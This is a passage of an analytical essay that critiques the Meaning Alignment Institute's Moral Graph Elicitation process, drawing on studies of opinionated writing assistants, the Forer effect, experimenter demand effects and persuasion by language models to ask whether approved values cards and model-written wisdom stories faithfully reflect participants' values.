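Choice blindness experiments depend on tricking participants, whereas writing assistants suggest wording openly, as MGE does. Several experiments have tested whether these suggestions change people's opinions on social and political issues, but none of them tested personal values.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large experiment of this kind. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant configured to argue one side. The assistant shifted both the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

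Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that people's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. According to the abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, most participants were unaware of the bias, and the suggestions influenced them more than similar text that they only read.

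Roughly 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested words, but their attitudes shifted too, so rejecting a suggestion evidently doesn't undo the effect of reading it. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had also warned people about the AI's bias, both before and after they wrote, "and nothing helped."

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people straight after they had written with an opinionated assistant, replaying each session on screen as they talked. They also analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. People began by thinking of their own experiences, as writers usually do, but when a suggestion appeared, often after a pause of a second or two, they started to evaluate it instead. Many accepted a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it or if it didn't contradict them. One participant had planned to write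 mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news and harassment, because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Seeing a suggestion on a subject strongly predicted writing about it, even after the researchers accounted for text copied directly from the assistant.

An MGE participant who checks a draft card is in a similar position. Saying whether she agrees with the card is much easier than saying what she cares about, and she could agree with dozens of cards. However, the researchers in all three studies told their assistants to take a side, which the Meaning Alignment Institute did not do with its chatbot. The results show that people can absorb a model's ideas without noticing, but they do not measure how much an interviewer would influence people if it were not told to persuade them.

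*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary models and a procedure closer to MGE's. In the main study, 1,501 people in the UK each gave their views on three political propositions as a rating, bullet points and a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on one of these. The researchers told people to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and asked which version they preferred for explaining that opinion to someone else.

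People edited the model's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most edits were minor. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those, they said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written. But 10,017 readers, who didn't know which paragraphs a model had written, found people more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100), more confident (by 7.8), much more informative (by 23.4) and less angry in the AI-assisted paragraphs than in the ones people wrote themselves. Most people had said they would not want AI to make them look more extreme.

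A model changed readers' impressions more when it had less to work from. Across the 20 qualities that readers rated out of 100, the average change was about 10 points when the model started from bullet points, but 5 or 6 when it had the person's full paragraph. Values cards start from a few short chat messages, so they may be closer to the bullet-point case.

A person's own paragraph may not accurately represent her opinion either. Someone who writes badly may sound less certain than she is, and the model may correct this. Röttger and colleagues can't rule this out, since they compared two texts and had no independent measure of what people thought. Such corrections would also explain why so many people said the model's version reflected their views better.

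A follow-up study makes this reply less convincing. The researchers had a model produce several paragraphs for each writer, then used a second model, trained on readers' ratings, to pick the one whose political stance it predicted would seem closest to the writer's own. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of people who preferred the AI version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. The selected paragraphs also sounded less clear, confident and knowledgeable, which probably made them less popular. When people approve a draft, they seem to be judging how good it makes them sound as well as how accurate it is, and improving one can worsen the other.

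### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

People may also approve a card because nearly everyone would. The Forer effect is the tendency to accept a general, mostly favourable description as a good account of oneself in particular, as people often do with horoscopes. It is named after the psychologist Bertram Forer, who gave his students a personality test in the late 1940s and then handed them all the same description. They generally rated it as very accurate.

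Values cards have some of the same features. They are favourable, because a card lists what a person cherishes and leaves out less flattering motives, such as being sick of arguing. They are also broad, and few parents would say they don't care about the things on the "Igniting Curiosity" card. Another card from the trial, "Inspiring Discipline", lists both role models who embody discipline and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined actions. Plenty of parents could sincerely approve both cards. If the chatbot shows a mother only one of them, her approval doesn't reveal which of the two values guides her more on a school night.

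The model's style may make cards even more alike. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares essays that people revised themselves with essays that language models revised in response to expert feedback. The models changed the essays far more than people did and roughly doubled the amount of both positive and negative emotional language, while people's changes went in different directions. Röttger and colleagues similarly found that readers rated AI-assisted paragraphs as more alike than people's own on most qualities. If all the cards are written in the same style, it is easier to mistake someone else's card for one's own.

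Cards did seem interchangeable across scenarios in MGE. Participants picked a card as wise about equally often whether it came from another scenario (38.3% of the time) or their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values generalise. A sceptic could read it as the Forer effect, since cards that suit anyone would also suit any scenario.

The way the system chose the cards weakens both readings. It took the 12 cards with the highest share of votes and the 12 newest, ranked them by how close they were to the participant's own value, and showed her the top six. She therefore saw cards from other scenarios only if they resembled her own. A parent who cared about curiosity might see a card about open-minded enquiry from the scenario about weapons, but probably not one about faith from the scenario about abortion. Given this selection, it is unsurprising that participants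 found cards from other scenarios as suitable as cards from their own.

The same figures are also evidence against the strongest sceptical view, that people will approve any pleasant description. If that were true, participants would have picked nearly all the cards they saw, but they passed over more than 60% of them, even though the system had chosen the cards for their similarity to the participant's own value. Still, people have more encouragement to be selective when choosing among six cards that aren't tied to any particular person than when judging a single card drafted after a friendly conversation.

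### What a high approval rate can hide

How strongly an endorsement indicates that a card is faithful depends on how often people also approve cards that misrepresent them. Suppose a chatbot drafts 200 cards, and people approve 95 of the 100 faithful ones and 80 of the 100 unfaithful ones. They approve 175 of the 200 cards, or 87.5%, which is close to the rate at which MGE's participants felt well represented. But only 95 of the 175 approved cards are faithful, so approval raises the probability that a card is faithful only from 50% to 54%.

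In general, if f is the share of cards that are faithful, a is the approval rate for faithful cards and b is the approval rate for unfaithful ones, then the share of approved cards that are faithful is:

f × a / (f × a + (1 − f) × b)

Very different assumptions can give the same total. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Faithful cards | Approval of faithful cards | Approval of unfaithful cards | Total approval | Approved cards that are faithful |
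|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 98% |
| 50% | 95% | 80% | 87.5% | 54% |
| 25% | 95% | 85% | 87.5% | 27% |

An organisation that knows only the total approval rate can't tell which row applies. The top row would vindicate MGE, and nothing in the trial rules it out. The bottom row would mean that most of the approved cards are wrong. Surveying more people would make the estimate of the total more precise, but it wouldn't help identify which row applies.

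Approval is a good test of whether a values card is faithful only if people reject most unfaithful cards. If half the cards were faithful and people approved 95% of those, they would have to reject about nine in ten unfaithful cards for 90% of the approved cards to be faithful. The evidence from swapped choices and writing assistants gives little reason to expect people to reject that many, although none of it measures how often people approve unfaithful values cards.

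Researchers learn more from rejections than from acceptances. In the example with 200 cards, participants reject 5 faithful cards and 20 unfaithful ones, so 80% of their rejections are correct. Researchers who want to know how good their cards are could therefore learn a lot by studying the few that participants reject or change.

This calculation treats each card as either faithful or not, though real cards can be partly right. "Faithful" here means that the card fits what mattered to the person before the interview, which is the relevant sense for long-held values. Tom's approval of the curiosity card may still be good evidence that he accepts the value now.

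### Free editing and the difficulty of faking

The best reply on behalf of MGE is that participants can ask for changes to the card until they are satisfied, rather than only approve or reject it. A mistake in the first draft therefore matters only if it survives, and a person who has just spent several minutes talking about her own life is well placed to catch it. Klingefjord and colleagues can add that a card lists particular things to pay attention to, which someone who has never lived by the value would struggle to recognise as hers. Anyone can approve of a slogan, but some honest people will find it foreign to attend to "sensations of openness or constriction" while speaking, which the trial's "Embodied Authenticity" card lists in connection with honesty.

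People sometimes correct a model's draft thoroughly. *Enhancing structured democratic dialogues* (Laouris, Kovacevic and Hallside, 2026) describes an online dialogue among experts about protecting society from AI. Twelve of them received a ChatGPT rewrite of a proposal they had written and decided what to do with it. In the published examples, participants restored text that the model had left out. One deleted a closing summary, and another sent back comments on the model's suggestions. Half of the twelve thought the rewrite hadn't made their proposal any more specific.

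The twelve experts each had an original to compare with the rewrite. A participant in MGE has only her chat messages, many of which answered the chatbot's questions. Even among the experts, seven found it helpful for organisers to supply an improved version for them to review and approve, while five preferred to use the AI themselves. Laouris and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have accepted suggestions passively.

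Being able to edit can also make people less careful. Several writers in the study by Bhat and colleagues felt in full control because they could always change the text. One noticed drifting from a neutral position but didn't mind, having assumed that any unwelcome suggestion could be removed later. When people did edit, they often shortened a sentence or swapped in a word they used more often, but kept the suggestion's framing. Such edits make the text sound more like the writer, but they don't make its content any more the writer's own. A values card edited this way would look as though the participant had examined it closely, even if they hadn't.

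In the invented example, suppose the 20 people who rejected an unfaithful card had it corrected and then approved it. Approval would rise from 175 cards to 195, or 97.5%, and the number of faithful cards among them would rise from 95 to 115, or 59%. Editing would raise the approval rate by 10 percentage points but the faithful share of approved cards by only about 5. The 80 unfaithful cards that people had already approved would remain unchanged, because nobody thought they needed correcting.

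A list of specific details can help people notice that a card is wrong, but how much it helps depends on who supplied the details. If Maya tells the chatbot about stopping to look at ants, and her card then mentions moments when a child becomes absorbed in something small, she supplied the substance and the model reworded it. Her approval confirms a description that her own story already supports. If the chatbot asks Tom about his son's eyes lighting up and the same phrase then appears on his card, he is approving the chatbot's suggestion for a second time. The researchers could mark in each transcript which items on the card the participant mentioned before the chatbot did. For those items, the argument that attentional policies are hard to fake would have some force.

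## Answers shaped by what participants think the interview wants

Joan approved the curiosity card because she wanted to finish, but other participants may approve a card because they want to help. People who agree to take part in a study usually hope it will succeed, and they pick up hints about what success would look like. These hints are called demand characteristics, and participants may adjust their answers to fit them.

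The idea comes from research on hypnosis. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes a search for a task so pointless that people would refuse it unless hypnotised. In one attempt, the experimenter gave each participant about 2,000 sheets of random digits to add up, took away the participant's watch and promised to return eventually. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. In another, participants had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they still carried on for several hours. Afterwards they said it must have been an endurance test or something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people per group, so they show how far some people will cooperate, but not how common this is.

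Orne concluded that people want to be a "good subject". They try to work out the purpose of a study and act in a way that supports it, mostly without being aware of it. Answers shaped this way can therefore be sincere or merely polite. A mother who senses that the researchers hope for something tender may say something tender and believe it. If she also wrongly believes that it has guided her for years, the interviewer's cues have helped her to confabulate.

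### Pleasing the researchers and other reasons to agree

Suppose the chatbot asks this mother whether it matters to her that her son feels listened to. She says yes, although she has never thought much about it. At least four pressures could explain her answer.

| Pressure | Why she says yes | What should change her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Demand characteristics | She thinks the researchers hope to find gentle values. | Telling her that they are interested in firmness |
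| Social desirability | Good parents are supposed to care about this. | Making sure nobody can connect the answer to her |
| Acquiescence | She tends to agree with whatever people put to her. | Asking whether it is *un*important, since she may agree with that too |
| Politeness | She doesn't want to disappoint whoever is asking. | Having somebody else ask |

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, distinguish demand from social desirability because the respectable answer may not be the one the researchers hope for. In a value interview, the two answers will often be the same. The mother may say something warm to seem respectable or to give the answer she thinks the researchers hope for, and a transcript alone can't show which reason moved her.

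### Cues in an MGE interview

The MGE chatbot opens with "Help us figure out how ChatGPT should respond to questions like this one", and adds that everyone's input helps. Participants seem to have wanted to help. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's first report on the trial, quotes one who wrote, "I'm happy to help improve ChatGPT." Wanting to help doesn't have to change anyone's answer, but it gives people a reason to prefer values that would suit any ChatGPT user. The mother may decide that her longing for a quiet evening isn't what the researchers want.

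The institute also paid its participants. According to Mummolo and Peterson's *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2018), workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace similar to Prolific, watch for what researchers expect because they could lose their pay if a researcher rejects their work.

The chatbot's repeated requests for something deeper are a stronger cue. A person who hears much the same question again after answering it will probably conclude that her answer wasn't good enough. The Meaning Alignment Institute presents the repetition as a protection, because people are unlikely to keep offering a marketing slogan when they are repeatedly asked what they really care about. That is plausible, but the institute concedes in a footnote that there is not always a value beneath a rule, and says that in such cases the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the person. A participant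 with nothing deeper to offer may therefore learn that she is expected to come up with something.

When a participant says something personal, the chatbot may thank her, which is a sign that she is giving the right kind of answer. She can move on to the voting only after accepting a card, so she also has to accept one to finish.

### Experiments that told people which answer to give

Researchers can measure demand by telling people which behaviour they expect. De Quidt and colleagues did this online with about 19,000 participants and 11 standard tasks from economics, such as sharing money with a stranger or choosing between risks. In the weaker version, the researchers told some participants they expected people to give, work or invest more than usual, and told others they expected less. The gap between the two groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers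 are spread). In the stronger version, they said "You will do us a favor if" and named the behaviour, and the gap averaged 0.6 standard deviations.

If answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the "more" group would outscore about 55% of the "less" group after the weak hint and about 73% after the strong request, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The weak hint hardly changed how hard people worked when their pay didn't depend on it, but it had a larger effect (0.29) on how much money they returned to a partner who had trusted them. Returning money has an obvious moral side, as value interviews do.

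In political surveys, the effects were smaller still. Mummolo and Peterson repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 people. One asked participants to choose between news items from outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC. Some first read that the researchers expected people to prefer an outlet friendly to their own party, while others read that people were expected to prefer a critical one because they often say they try to be open-minded. Neither message made participants' choices fit the prediction better. An offer of 25 cents for answering as predicted made a difference in some experiments, but not on average.

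One objection is that the participants weren't paying attention. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) attributes this explanation to a researcher named Sood. Mummolo and Peterson's data offer some support for it. About a third of people who received no hint could pick the hypothesis from a list of six or seven. In the first experiments, stating the hypothesis outright raised that share by only 10 to 22 percentage points, which means many people missed what they had read a few minutes earlier.

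Later research still points towards small effects. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports no evidence of demand effects among 2,254 participants who received explicit cues. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, put strong pressure on participants in a laboratory, on Prolific and on Mechanical Turk, and found a very limited response. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the recent evidence on these effects and conclude that their potential impact is limited and that good design normally deals with it.

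The economists' bluntest request had the largest effect, and it moved answers in the direction they asked for. This counts against an objection Orne might have raised, that these experiments tested the wrong kind of cue. He suspected that hints work best when they convey the purpose without being obvious, and that people who notice them too clearly try especially hard to be honest. Even so, it seems that an announced purpose alone would usually shift answers only slightly, so MGE's opening appeal is probably not its main problem.

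### What changes when the interviewer replies

The experiments with explicit hints told people what the researchers expected, then gave them fixed tasks or questions. No interviewer reacted to their answers. Mummolo and Peterson give this as one reason to expect small effects online. In laboratories, they say, demand comes mainly from subtle cues that researchers give while dealing with participants directly, and an online survey prevents this. A chatbot interviewer can give such cues when it responds to participants' answers.

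A survey respondent has to work out the study's aim from a sentence or two and keep it in mind, but an MGE participant can find it by trial and error. When she offers a rule, the chatbot asks what lies behind it, and when she tells a story about her son, it thanks her and asks what she noticed. She can learn which kind of answer moves the conversation along without ever thinking about the researchers. Inattention will protect her from this influence less than it protects a survey respondent, because she has to write a reply to each message.

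Mummolo and Peterson tested whether a hint changed the difference in answers between people who saw different versions of a question. A hint that shifted everyone's answers by the same amount would have left that difference unchanged. This test suits researchers who want to know whether they can trust their experiments, but a value interview reports the answers themselves, so a shift that everyone shares would show up in the results.

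Such a shift could look like agreement. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that people's underlying values seem more alike than their slogans, and considers much of the apparent disagreement between people an illusion. That may be true, but answers would also move closer together if Republicans and Democrats both sensed that they were expected to give personal, kind and apolitical ones. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to change the cues and see whether the agreement remains.

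None of these studies measured demand in a chatbot value interview, so nobody can say from them how much the replies add.

### Candour and politeness towards machines

A machine interviewer might reduce these effects, because no human is present to impress. *It's only a computer* (2014), a paper on clinical interviews, predicts that people who talk to a virtual interviewer will be less afraid to disclose things about themselves and will do less to manage the impression they make. In line with this, Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants deferred more to a supposedly human interviewer than to a computer, and tried harder to engage or appease the supposed human.

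Other research suggests that people are polite to computers too. Reeves and Nass (1996) suggest that if one of them phoned to ask how you liked their book, you would probably say it was fine, but you might be less positive if somebody else phoned. Similarly, they found that people rated a computer's performance higher when they answered the questions on that computer than on a different one. Tourangeau (2001) describes a broader argument from this research, that even the wording of a text-only tutoring program can make people react as they would to a person, and may lead them to give socially desirable answers.

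Both findings could be true, because the researchers made different comparisons. Aharoni and Fridlund compared a computer with a supposed human, while Reeves and Nass compared a computer that people were evaluating with one they were not. People might feel less pressure to please a chatbot than a human interviewer, but more than they would feel when filling in a questionnaire. The comparison with a questionnaire matters more for MGE, which offers an alternative to voting on written statements.

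Reeves and Nass's result is also relevant to the step of MGE where the chatbot presents the card and then asks whether it is accurate. A participant who would freely criticise the card to someone else may hesitate to criticise it to the chatbot.

Chatbots are also less likely to make people more candid about flattering values. People who fear that a human would think badly of them may admit to a machine that they drink too much or have broken the law, but they have no such fear about a flattering value. A chatbot may well help the mother say that she is mostly sick of arguing, but it gives her no special reason to doubt a compliment. She can also guess that the researchers will read what she writes, since they asked for her help.

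All these studies predate chatbots that can discuss someone's life in fluent prose. Such a chatbot could seem more like a person, so participants might be more polite to it. But people who use one every day may be used to correcting it.

### What MGE's exit survey measured

After the interview and the votes, participants in the 2023 trial answered a short survey about the experience. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that 71% said the process clarified their thinking. In the paper, Klingefjord and colleagues add that 75.2% gained respect for the other participants and 70.3% learned something about other people's values.

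Demand may have raised these figures, because asking people whether a process clarified their thinking suggests that it was supposed to. Similarly, Orne says that even the dullest student who is tested before and after a treatment realises that the researchers expect some change. MGE's participants didn't take a test of clarity beforehand, so the survey relies on their own impression of how much they had changed.

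The economists' results can be used to estimate roughly how much this could matter, assuming that the opinions behind the ratings follow a bell curve. If demand had raised those opinions by as much as the weak hint did, about 66% of participants would have reported clearer thinking without demand, instead of 71%. If it had raised them by as much as the strong request did, the figure would fall to about 48%. For respect, the figures are about 71% and 53%. Even on the harsher assumption, roughly half the participants would have had a good experience. Dismissing the whole survey as flattery would therefore be unreasonable, although a value that the chatbot suggested can feel as clarifying as one the participant already held.

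It is also hard to tell whether the result on respect reflects respect for fellow citizens or for well-written cards. The institute's summary says that people gained respect for those "across the political divide", but its fuller account describes a question about other participants, whose values people had just seen on cards written by GPT-4. Röttger and colleagues found that readers judge AI-assisted writing about political opinions to be less angry and more informative than what people write themselves. A participant might respect the person described on a card and feel quite differently about the message that person first typed.

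According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, both Republicans and Democrats said in the survey that they would trust the process to create a wise version of ChatGPT, and Republicans were especially likely to say so. Both groups also thought their own contributions would probably help create it. The institute is particularly proud of the second result because it thinks voters in ordinary elections rarely feel that their votes count. But the chatbot had opened by telling participants that everyone's input helps, and they had no way of checking what would happen to theirs, so their answers may mainly show that they believed the chatbot.

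The institute warns that people were judging only the process, since nobody had used a model trained on the moral graph. It expects satisfaction to fall once the graph has consequences that some people dislike.

### The comparison with two Polis groups

Klingefjord and colleagues compared these ratings with those from two further groups of 300 people, each representative of the United States on the same measures, who used Polis. One group repeated Anthropic and CIP's consultation, using its question "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" and the first 25 of its seed statements. The other discussed the girl considering an abortion. MGE scored higher than Polis on every relevant question in the exit survey.

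The group that discussed abortion is a better control than one might expect because it saw the same opening request for help as MGE's participants, including the line about everyone's input. If people gave high ratings to any researchers who asked for help with ChatGPT, this group should have done so too. MGE's lead over Polis therefore can't come only from a general wish to please or enthusiasm about improving ChatGPT.

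The comparison doesn't control for personal attention. MGE participants talked about their own lives with an interviewer that asked about their experiences and thanked them for describing them, then received a card about what they cherish, while Polis participants voted on strangers' statements. Most people enjoy it when someone takes an interest in them, and they may rate a process more highly for that reason, regardless of how well it records their values. The attention would also give them more reason to be polite about the interviewer afterwards.

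The groups differed in other ways too. MGE's participants picked one of three scenarios, while everyone in the second Polis group had to discuss abortion. That group's 25 seed statements were the first replies MGE's participants had typed to the chatbot, before it questioned them. Its members therefore read other people's unedited opening remarks about abortion, while MGE's participants read finished cards. This difference alone could explain why one group came away with more respect for the other participants. Klingefjord and colleagues also recruited a separate sample for each of the three processes and don't report assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in ways that matching on age, sex and politics would miss.

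This matters when the ratings serve as evidence that the cards are faithful. It matters less to an organisation that only wants to know which process people prefer, since personal attention is part of what MGE offers. To separate the effect of that attention from the effect of MGE's probing and drafting, a third group could have talked for just as long to a chatbot that showed the same interest and gave the same thanks, but never asked for anything deeper and left participants to write their own cards. If that group had felt equally clear about its values and equally well represented, MGE's probing and drafting would explain little of its ratings.

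## Model-written stories and votes on which value is wiser

A developer can't use a values card to choose between two conflicting values. MGE settles the choice by asking participants whether the fictional people in GPT-4's stories became wiser when they moved from one value to another.

Klingefjord and colleagues call value A wiser than value B in some context if a person who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there. This can happen because A clarifies what was important about B or balances it with something else that matters. The idea that moral learning consists of such gains comes from Taylor. Merely starting to care about something different is a "shift in focus" and doesn't count. The distinction is hard to apply to two cards alone, but the researchers found that people could apply it when given a story.

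### How GPT-4 writes a gain in wisdom

The system writes stories in the background during the trial. One prompt groups cards that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of each other, and further prompts take GPT-4 through a pair step by step. The paper's worked example moves from the "Inspiring Discipline" card to the "Igniting Curiosity" card for situations where motivation is an issue.

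| Question for GPT-4 | Its answer, shortened |
|---|---|
| What were both values really about? | A sense of achievement and personal growth |
| What was clarified about the first value? | Curiosity can drive growth and achievement more powerfully than discipline alone |
| How did "examples of discipline" change? | Curious people can be inspiring role models too |
| How did "strategies for instilling discipline" change? | Guiding someone towards their passions takes their place |
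| How did the "sense of achievement" from disciplined actions change? | Following one's curiosity can be even more fulfilling |

Participants see only the two cards and the finished story, which is about 110 words long. Its narrator used to believe that discipline was the key to success, stuck to routines, and often felt exhausted and uninspired. Then, after a chat with a friend about astronomy, the narrator happily spent hours on research, with "no need for discipline or force". The narrator concludes that curiosity can lead to growth and achievement "in a more enjoyable and sustainable way".

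The first two questions in the table would be leading if put to a person. One assumes that both values are really about the same thing, and the other that the move clarified something. GPT-4's answer can hardly be that some parents insist on homework because they think a child should do his duty, since the story would then have no shared good to build on.

### What a yes can mean

Suppose the strict mother reads this story, in which discipline made the narrator miserable, curiosity made the narrator happy, and nothing went wrong afterwards. She can truthfully answer that the narrator became wiser, because that is what happens in the story, without believing that curiosity is wiser than discipline for her son. He already spends all his time at the computer, presumably on things that interest him, and her problem is getting him to do homework that he finds uninteresting.

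A participant might say yes while thinking that the narrator has added curiosity to discipline and will still need discipline when a tax return is due. The moral graph would record her yes as a vote for curiosity in place of discipline. Klingefjord and colleagues concede in a footnote that the stories make it more likely, but can't guarantee, that people use "wiser" in the intended sense.

GPT-4 could just as easily have written the opposite story, in which the narrator chases every new interest and leaves projects half-finished until a friend suggests twenty minutes at the piano every morning. By spring she can play a piece she loves. In this story, both values are about the joy of getting good at something, and discipline serves that joy better. Many people who approve the astronomy story would probably approve this one too. If most did, the direction of the edge would depend on which story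 the system happened to write. The paper reports no control in which participants read the same pair in reverse, so nobody knows how many would still favor curiosity if they did.

The researchers call susceptibility to model bias an "obvious drawback" of the method. They suggest that real accounts of changed values, taken from participants' own chats, might one day replace the stories GPT-4 invents. This would help because real people remember awkward details and can be wrong in different directions. But people who are glad they changed will describe the change as a gain, and those who regret it may not mention it. The system would therefore need to look for parents who moved from curiosity to discipline after a bad school year as well as parents who moved the other way.

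A consistent bias would do more harm than random errors, and the published examples lean one way. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's first report, voters judged it wiser to help a confused person engage with the confusion than to help them follow their intuition, and wiser to help people explore viewpoints than to hand them a list. The winner among the religious values was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which stresses the individual's relationship with their faith and their conscience. Americans may really think these values are wiser, but the results also fit the bias towards autonomy and away from tradition that Yun and colleagues found in a model's account of people's values.

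### Contested edges, cycles and fairness

The institute's first report offers the lack of disagreement as evidence that people converge. Of 71 candidate edges with enough votes to consider, the researchers dropped only two because voters disagreed about which value was wiser. (The later paper, whose graph has 100 edges, says that they left out conflicts about 4% of the time.)

Contested edges would be just as rare if people found the stories convincing. According to the first report, voters could call a move an increase in wisdom, a decrease, or a change to an unrelated or parallel concern, or say they were unsure. An edge counted as contested only if a substantial minority voted for the opposite direction. Hardly anyone would say that the happy astronomer had become less wise, whatever they thought of discipline. The researchers also discarded edges where the answers were too scattered across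 the four options. The institute doesn't report how many, though that number would be more informative, because readers who call two values unrelated haven't accepted the story's account of how they are connected.

Each edge also received few votes. If 500 people judged three stories each, they cast 1,500 votes, or at most 15 per edge on average, so a substantial minority could be four people.

Klingefjord and colleagues also point out that the graph is coherent, with only one small cycle. A cycle arises when voters hold that B is wiser than A, C is wiser than B, and A is wiser than C. However, a graph this sparse has little room for cycles. It takes 84 links to join 85 values in one piece, so if each of the 100 edges links a different pair, 16 of them close a loop:

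100 − 84 = 16

If the graph is in several pieces, each extra piece adds one more loop. Suppose a coin toss decided the direction of every edge. A loop of three values would then form a cycle 2 times in 8, and a loop of four 2 times in 16. Sixteen separate loops of three would produce about four cycles, and sixteen loops of four would produce two. One cycle is fewer than that, but the difference is too small to show much. Convincing stories would produce fewer cycles than coin tosses anyway. If GPT-4 consistently favoured the more exploratory value and participants approved everything it wrote, the graph would have no cycles, because every edge would point towards the more exploratory value.

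The third result comes from a question at the end, when participants saw their own value beside two neighbours in the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. Of these participants, 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, the researchers describe what appears to be the same figure as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winner over their own. That is a much stronger claim, because people can think their value's position is fair and still prefer it to the winner.

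People convinced by the stories would naturally call the result fair. The system picks stories close to each participant's own card, so someone with a card about discipline may have just read why curiosity is better. Even an unconvinced participant might say yes out of respect for a majority, or because all three cards sound pleasant. Interpreting the 89% requires knowing how many people also call a position fair when researchers shuffle the cards.

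### How far language models shift opinions

The best current measurements of persuasion by language models come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a persuader, and rated it again. The typical discussion took 14 minutes. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to a leading AI model moved about 13 points towards the proposal. The shift was 4.7 points for those who talked to ordinary people and 8.3 for those who talked to elite competitive debaters. Among participants who began on the opposing side, 48% ended up in favour after talking to a model.

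When the researchers asked participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This suggests that the models have little lasting effect on people's opinions, but they could still affect a moral graph, because MGE collects each vote straight after the story, when any effect should be strongest.

The models seem to have won by giving more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to a debater's length and speed, they made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. The astronomy story contains no checkable claims, so it can't work that way. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or open questions were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

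In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 76,977 people, some of whom only read a 200-word message written by a model, a format closer to MGE's. Conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points, or 41%, more than its written message did, which implies that the message alone moved them by about 7 points (2.94 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 7.2). Among the strategies given to the conversing models, an instruction to use facts and evidence worked best. The second-best strategy was only 1.37 points more effective than a plain instruction to be persuasive, so storytelling, which was also tested, can't have added more than that.

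Research on stories themselves is mixed. *ARGUS* (2026) reports that more story-like arguments were more likely to succeed on ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to change their minds, but this is only a correlation. In an experiment with American parents, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) found that model-written letters about the climate raised empathic concern but did not consistently change behaviour.

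All these studies measured whether people changed their own views or behaviour, whereas MGE participants judge a stranger. Someone who opposes a policy has to shift their position before a persuader succeeds, but the strict mother can agree that an imaginary astronomer is better off without changing her own values. A story can therefore win her vote, and the graph would then be wrong about what she values. In the policy studies, as in MGE's stories but not its interviews, the models had instructions to favour one side.

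The closest thing to a reversed story is an experiment on everyday dilemmas in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026). In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds a buyer who will pay $300. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each side, and 189 people read either the generous or the selfish advice on six such dilemmas. Their judgements differed by about 13 points on a 100-point scale depending on which advice they read. It made no difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a philosopher.

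The institute hopes that far more capable AI systems could one day add values and edges to the moral graph for people to check. It says this would be safe only if a system could not produce moral reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary transitions. GPT-4o could already argue either side of a broken promise well enough to sway people, though they rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100 and the generous advice at 79.

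### When learning from a story is fair

Klingefjord and colleagues answer much of this well by comparing the stories to deliberative democracy, in which citizens hear one another's reasons before they decide. Evidence that changes a juror's mind hasn't necessarily biased her, and a vote on two cards without stories would only collect first impressions. If the mother had never considered that discipline might be a means to something else, she has learned something from the story. Most participants also said in the exit survey that they had learned about other people's values and gained respect for them.

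The reply shows that a story isn't unfair merely because it changes votes. But people in a deliberation can respond to each other's arguments, and nobody in the astronomy story argued for discipline. The gain in respect doesn't show that the story was fair either, because the form of a story can produce it. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) found that people who read AI-written stories full of experiences reported more respect and trust towards those with other perspectives than people who read stories full of opinions.

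Landes and colleagues distinguish deferring to advice from weighing its reasons for oneself. In their third study, a model that gave good reasons for its moral recommendation persuaded people no more than one that gave none, although absurd reasons may have put people off. Participants apparently checked that the advice wasn't silly and then went along with it. If MGE's voters read stories the same way, a yes vote shows only that the move seemed reasonable to them.

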